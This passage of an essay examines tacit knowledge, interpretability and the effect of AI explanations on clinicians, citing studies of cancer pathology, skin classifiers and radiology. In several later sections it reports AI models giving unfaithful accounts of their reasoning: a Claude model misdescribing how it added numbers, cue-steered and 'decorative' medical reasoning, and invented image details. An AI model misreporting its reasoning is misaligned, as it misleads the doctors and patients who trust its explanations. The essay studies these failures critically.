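His example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is closer to Mukherjee's. A medical student attends a course on diagnosing lung disease from X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches between them, and the experts seem to be making up everything they describe. After weeks of looking at new pictures and listening to the radiologists, the student gradually stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, and then the scars and signs of disease in them. The student heard the radiologists' words from the start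 but understood them only while learning to see what they described. A neural network also learns from many pictures and experts' verdicts, but a classifier that outputs only probabilities cannot discuss what the pictures show.

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies gave tacit knowledge a more exact meaning, which people can test in a machine. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions:

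- The system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Inputs with a shared meaning lead to their outputs through a shared internal mechanism.
- Those inputs have a common property inside the system that sets the mechanism going.

Budding imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". If it has memorised each sentence separately, it has no tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, even if every answer is right. If one component handles all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, the network may have some. The two kinds of network can behave identically, but researchers can tell them apart by altering components. In the second kind, altering the Eiffel Tower component should change all the Eiffel Tower answers together and leave those about the Brandenburg Gate the same.

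Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because the internal pattern for a word like "coffee" varies with its context. Budding replies that language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity is enough to meet the condition. Her evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Its answers to reworded questions usually changed too, while its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. But a later team found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the place where the fact seemed to be stored. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

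In this sense, "tacit" means that nobody can simply read the rule off the system, though researchers might still discover and describe it through experiments. A possible example is the unit in a skin-cancer network that responds to scale bars.

The sociologist Harry Collins is more doubtful about machines. He accepts that some tacit knowledge could in principle be written down, including the physics of riding a bicycle, which people can't calculate fast enough to use. But he thinks that another kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a community, and that people learn it by taking part. Riding in traffic, for instance, depends on what other road users expect. Deciding which doubtful moles to biopsy is similar, because clinics' customs differ and change. A network with fixed weights would keep the customs of its training data. This is a good reason to doubt that a classifier has all of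 a dermatologist's expertise, but it doesn't show that people can't describe the expertise it does have.

### The argument that nobody could write it down

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that nobody could write such skill down even in principle. The argument concerns large language models, but Cheng extends it to any system that learns a complex skill by adjusting continuous parameters:

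1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of readable rules describes what it does with every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing experts and writing down if-then rules.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

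The flaw is in step 4. The expert systems people built were weaker, but nobody has built the rules in step 2, which match the model by definition. Cheng needs to show that no possible set of rules could match the model, and a history of failed attempts cannot prove that. A trained network is also already a finite list of multiplications and additions, which a person with enough time could carry out on paper. The list is unreadable because it is long and complex, and both are matters of degree.

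Cheng also argues that the parts of a skill depend on each other continuously. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, and so on. If-then rules describe this poorly, but physicists routinely write equations for quantities that depend on each other. Cheng is inconsistent here too, saying first that a thick enough manual could describe the butcher's skill in theory, and later that this is impossible in principle.

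A weaker claim still holds, which is that a short description will leave something out. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs. Researchers have to try such descriptions to find out how much they leave out and whether that matters.

### Unspoken skill on paper

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 conversations in which a young pupil had made a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and an expert maths teacher's reply. They asked the model to write down the steps experts follow when deciding how to respond. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

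The team then asked 456 people who had never tutored maths to each reply to five mistakes, using one of the guides or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices fell short of the experts, after statistical adjustment.

| Guide the novices received | Average gap to experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Experts' own three-step guide | 0.43 |
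| Model's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Model's guide from the conversations, in any format | −0.09 |

The last guide beat the experts' own by about half a point. The clear improvement was in caring, where the difference was 0.82 points, while the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. The result seems to support Polanyi, because the experts' replies apparently contained something they had left out of their interviews. But the model's second step was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, which most teachers could have suggested themselves, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". The format also mattered, because the advantage disappeared when the model was limited to three steps.

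Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's scores, though more closely on caring than on usefulness. The experiment shows that a model can turn examples of expert behaviour into advice that helps beginners, but it is weaker evidence that the advice captures the difficult part of the skill.

### A tissue feature in colon cancer

In a medical case, researchers started with a network's skill and ended with something pathologists could use at a microscope. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a network to predict deaths from stage II and III colorectal cancer, using tissue slides from 3,652 patients. They told it how long patients had survived but not which features of the tissue to use. For each patient *i* who died of the cancer, training tried to increase this fraction:

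*e*^*f*(*X*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^*f*(*X*ⱼ)

Here *f*(*X*) is the risk score that the network calculates from a patient's slides. The sum covers patient *i* and everyone else whose death or last check-up came no earlier. The network was therefore trained to give higher scores to patients who died sooner. On two groups of new patients, its AUC for survival at five years was 0.70 and 0.69, which is useful but far from perfect.

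The team then tried to find out what the scores depended on. Nine facts that doctors already record, such as how far the tumour had spread, accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores. So the researchers used a second network to sort small patches of tissue by appearance into 200 kinds. The amounts of each kind in a patient's slides accounted for 73% of the variation in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the kinds accounted for about 60%, and pathologists could describe all ten in words.

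One group of patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells close to fat, and the team called this the tumour-adipose feature. These patches had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest group averaged 0.97. The feature predicted survival even among tumours that had all grown to the same recorded depth. This suggests the network had not simply learned to recognise tumours deep enough to reach fat, which doctors already know is a bad sign.

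People could also learn to recognize the feature. Five people judged whether each of 200 patches contained it. The two pathologists were right 87% and 90.5% of the time, and the three non-pathologists 90% to 95.5%.

Recognising a patch on a screen is easier than examining a whole slide, so L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the feature on whole slides at a hospital in Monza, Italy (*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, 2023). Two pathologists studied examples, discussed them and practised on old cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients under ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and graded the feature as absent, present in one place, in several places or widespread.

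Patients in whom the tumour-adipose feature was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, after adjustment for cancer stage. Smaller amounts made no clear difference. The pathologists agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread, but 72% of the time on its exact grade. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes the work as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

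The feature was less new than that suggests. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared it with a sign that pathologists had found independently, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. About 67% of the patches that showed the network's feature also showed this sign, and none of 125 patches without the feature did. Among patients whose tumours showed no direct contact, the network's feature was not linked to significantly worse survival, so the pathologists' narrower definition may be the better one. In *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), a study of more than 4,000 patients, direct contact was also more common among tumours that a network had rated high-risk.

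This is good evidence against Cheng's claim that the valuable part of a network's skill is the part nobody can explain. The tumour-adipose feature alone predicted five-year survival almost as well as the full network did, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.68. But at least a fifth of the variation in the network's scores remained unexplained, and the pathologists, like Polanyi's student, needed pictures and practice as well as a description to learn to recognise the feature.

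### What skin classifiers use

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five skin classifiers of the kind in Mukherjee's essay. One was a reconstruction of Esteva's network, trained on the original data. For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to alter pictures of moles until the classifier's output changed. Two dermatologists compared thousands of the resulting pairs and wrote down what differed, without knowing which picture had been classified as malignant.

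Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The number of colours mattered too. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. The team checked the effect of pinkness by changing the colour of 20,260 images. The reconstruction of Esteva's network rated pinker pictures as more benign, while a phone app called Scanoma rated them as more malignant.

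The dermatologists could report only differences they noticed and had words for, so the classifiers may also rely on patterns nobody would think to name. The journal version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) applies the same idea to eye disease. A program adds signs of disease to a picture of a healthy retina until the classifier changes its answer, while keeping the patient's pattern of blood vessels.

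A simpler method is to ask the model, if it can answer in words, but its explanation can be wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59, and could put its method into words. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

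### Why the feature goes with the disease

Pathologists can now recognise the tumour-adipose feature, but nobody has established why tumour cells next to fat are a bad sign. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that obesity or bowel inflammation may be involved, that nearby fat cells may help the cancer, or that the feature may reflect a tumour with an irregular, invasive edge. Reitsam and colleagues found that patients whose tumours had high activity in two genes for handling fatty acids tended to do worse, which would make sense if the cancer feeds on fat. But this is a correlation in stored data. A laboratory could test the idea by blocking one of those genes in tumour cells grown beside fat cells to see if they spread less.

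That would be knowing why in Mukherjee's sense, and doctors also need it to judge the features that skin classifiers use. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, so a classifier that responds to them may be using a real clue. A pink tint probably comes from the camera or the lighting. Both can change a classifier's answer in the same way, and people can tell which one is relevant to melanoma only because they know something about sunlight, skin and cameras.

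## Do explanations help clinicians and patients?

The skin classifier in Mukherjee's essay gave only probabilities. Doctors and patients can now ask a large language model, which gives a diagnosis and then writes out reasons for it. The diagnoses can be very good. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, an older OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right for 67.1% of 76 emergency patients at initial triage, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

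In his 2022 talk to radiologists, five years after the essay, Mukherjee complained that most neural networks don't indicate why they call a lesion malignant. Written reasons seem to meet that complaint, but they are worth having only if they help people make better decisions, and they show how the network reached its diagnosis only if they are true.

### What a persuasive explanation can cost

An explanation can make a doctor more willing to follow a machine's advice without making the doctor better at telling good advice from bad. This leads to over-reliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong.

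Suppose a program's advice is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor who ignores it is right 60% of the time. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the doctor follows and *b* the share of wrong advice. The doctor's accuracy is then:

0.8 × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.6] + 0.2 × (1 − *b*) × 0.6

The first part covers cases where the advice is right and the doctor either follows it or ignores it and reaches the right answer alone. In the remaining cases the advice is wrong, so the doctor can only be right by ignoring it.

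| Explanation (invented figures) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 79.6% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 78.0% |
| Helps the doctor spot errors | 90% | 30% | 85.2% |

A doctor who always followed the program's advice would be right 80% of the time, so only the last explanation makes the doctor and program together more accurate than the program alone.

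Persuasion doesn't always lower accuracy, though. In this example, following one more percentage point of the right advice adds 0.32 points to accuracy, and following one more point of the wrong advice costs only 0.12. If an explanation raised both rates by ten points, the doctor would gain two points overall. An experiment that reports only average accuracy could therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful. (The example also assumes that the doctor does equally well on the cases the program gets wrong. In practice these may be harder for the doctor too.)

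### Moles, members of the public and family doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found much the same pattern in people without medical training. They asked 623 people to judge whether each of 12 pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without help from a program that got two of the pictures wrong. Everyone saw the program's prediction and its confidence level. Some also saw a heat map, a set of similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images.

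| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the program was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did the most damage when the program was wrong, but it still gave the largest overall gain because the program was right five times out of six. If people had reacted the same way to a program that was right less than about 58% of the time, the written explanation would have done worse than the prediction alone.

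The team also tested 153 primary care doctors on a much harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph alone. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.268).

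Xu and his co-authors conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, because it barely changed their accuracy. This is weak evidence, since doctors whose accuracy starts at 11.5% have little to lose. Better evidence that expertise helps is that 320 medical students relied on the program more than the doctors did on the same task. Even the doctors deferred more when they saw the program's answer before forming their own. With written explanations, the share who were right only when the program was right rose by 19 points.

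### Heat maps and a biased model

A heat map can show a doctor that a program is relying on the wrong part of an image, but the doctor has to notice this and then discount the prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians do so. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed the histories, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

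For some patients, the predictions came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Only half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions.

| Predictions shown | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

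The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and even this could have been chance. The uncertainty ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The maps were not subtle, since they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But as in Adebayo's dog-breed experiment, seeing the explanation was not enough.

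Heat maps may add little even when the program is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a program's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

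The kind of explanation also affects how quickly doctors accept AI advice. In a 2024 experiment, 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays each, with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Half saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare. When the advice was right, the physicians with boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those with comparison X-rays 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too small a difference to show which was better. The physicians with boxes spent less time considering the advice and accepted it faster, whether or not it was right, so their higher accuracy did not come from checking more carefully.

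### Step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case, and asked them to type in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others got one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

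The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than the group given the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given only the diagnosis. The uncertainty around the last difference was wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Spitzer and his co-authors think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list.

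| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns cover cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. There, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed right and wrong advice at almost the same rates as those who saw only a diagnosis. The clearest difference came when GPT-4 had the right diagnosis but gave a faulty explanation. Radiologists then followed 94.0% of the advice that came with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of the diagnoses given alone. The reasoning seems to have persuaded radiologists more than it helped them check the advice.

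Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it was right five points more often than when it gave a bare diagnosis, which could account for a good part of the 7.2-point gain. The step-by-step group still did better after the team adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. The advantage was no longer significant when the team looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, but this left fewer cases.

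The list did badly partly because it could leave out the right answer and still look complete. One patient had melanoma that had spread from her eye. The step-by-step output included this diagnosis, but the list contained metastatic carcinoma, three diseases of the eye socket and sarcoidosis.

### Well-argued mistakes

A team at Seoul National University Hospital looked more closely at what happens when a model gives a good argument for the wrong diagnosis. Their study appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026 and is described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, first alone and then with a language model. Some used GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while others used GPT-4o, which worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

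Better-written explanations made readers more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 1.71 times as high with a better explanation, so a reader who would otherwise have accepted it half the time would accept it about 63% of the time. In one case the model misidentified a tumour in a woman's chest as a synovial sarcoma and explained its diagnosis confidently, and four of five readers agreed. More expert readers were less likely to accept such mistakes.

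The researchers rated the explanations but did not assign good and bad ones at random, so some of the effect may come from the cases themselves. If a tumour looks like a sarcoma, a convincing argument for sarcoma is easier to write and easier to believe. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the cases came from a teaching collection, so they were probably harder than a radiologist's usual work.

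This helps explain why experiments on explanations disagree. If a test includes only correct advice, persuasion will look like a benefit, because there is no wrong advice for people to accept. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports such a test, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have had a different effect. Experiments also differ in how accurate the program is, how much the readers know, and what the explanations are compared with. An explained diagnosis may easily be more helpful than no AI at all without being more helpful than an unexplained diagnosis from the same program.

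Written reasons do have one advantage over heat maps, in that they contain claims a doctor can check. If a model's stated reason for a diagnosis is several masses in the liver, a radiologist can look for them. A patient or a doctor working outside their specialty may not be able to, and will then have little except the quality of the writing to judge the explanation by.

### Are the reasons true?

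A faithful explanation describes what produced the answer. The written explanations in the skin experiment could not do this, because GPT-4V wrote them after a different network had made the prediction. In one case, that network wrongly classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V then gave a textbook argument for melanoma, including the claim that one half of the mole did not match the other.

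A model's explanation of its own answer is more likely to be faithful, but it can still be wrong, as Claude's was when asked how it had added two numbers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with misleading cues, which the models never mentioned in their explanations. A doctor cannot detect this by checking the explanation for medical errors, since every statement in it may be correct. Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer and the reasons change with it.

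Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with 14 language models and multiple-choice medical questions. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. In one question, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". A small open model from Meta still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, and the reasoning did not mention the new detail.

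That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. A doctor might also pass over a detail that made no difference to the answer.

Two other tests are more convincing. In one, the team damaged the models' written reasoning, for example by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and had the models continue from the damaged version. Accuracy hardly changed. In the other, the models answered without writing any reasoning, and accuracy did not fall. The models therefore did not seem to need their written reasoning for these questions. But most of the models were small and much weaker than today's best, and a harder case might force a model to rely on its written steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) raises the same problem for clinical decision support, where a model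 may answer correctly but cite medical concepts that did not influence its answer.

Models can also describe images they have not seen. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models, when asked about images they had not been given, answered anyway and invented details such as number plates and expiry dates. For every combination of model and test, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. A small model trained only on the text of questions and answers beat the leading models and human radiologists on a set of chest X-ray questions.

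The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers, much as a ruler beside a mole can give away the diagnosis. The models may still use images when they have them, but a fluent description of a shadow on the lung is poor evidence that a model found the shadow on the scan. A hospital could test for this by withholding the image and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a model points out a real mass in the liver, the mass is evidence for the diagnosis however the model reached it. The radiologist can judge the explanation on its merits, as they would a colleague's argument. But an unfaithful explanation won't reveal that a program relied on ink or a patient's age, which the doctor needs to know. Jabbour's heat maps did reveal such a reliance, and clinicians followed the biased model anyway. Faithfulness and usefulness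 therefore need separate tests.

### Patients and the law

Many patients may care more about accuracy than explanations. In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two British citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could explain more. They preferred accuracy for the two medical uses they considered, but gave explanations equal or greater weight for the two uses outside medicine. However, the jurors knew how accurate each system was supposed to be, and a patient with a worrying scan often won't know that.

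An explanation may not help that patient much anyway. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist using a program that gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and produces a heat map. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist cannot answer. Ankolekar cites surveys in which between 22% and 58% of EU citizens had difficulty with the health information they needed, and warns that more technical detail could lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor. In the skin experiment, the explanations that members of the public could read most easily misled them most.

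US law gives software makers a reason to provide explanations to doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, so the maker of a skin classifier cannot avoid regulation by adding an explanation. Jabbour's experiment gives grounds to doubt the assumption behind the exemption, that clinicians who can review the software's reasons will catch its errors.

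The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives patients the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision that a machine makes entirely by itself. In medicine a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the right seldom applies. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation.

The EU's AI Act goes further and gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions. The right covers only the uses in one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems, which includes emergency triage but not diagnostic devices as a class. Ankolekar presents it more broadly, as a legal basis for questioning medical recommendations in general. The Act as passed in 2024 starts this right on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing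 the rules for high-risk systems, on which the right depends.

Neither EU law defines a meaningful explanation. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer those questions after the appointment. This requires good evidence of how often the network is wrong and for which patients, but nobody needs to know how the network reached its answer.
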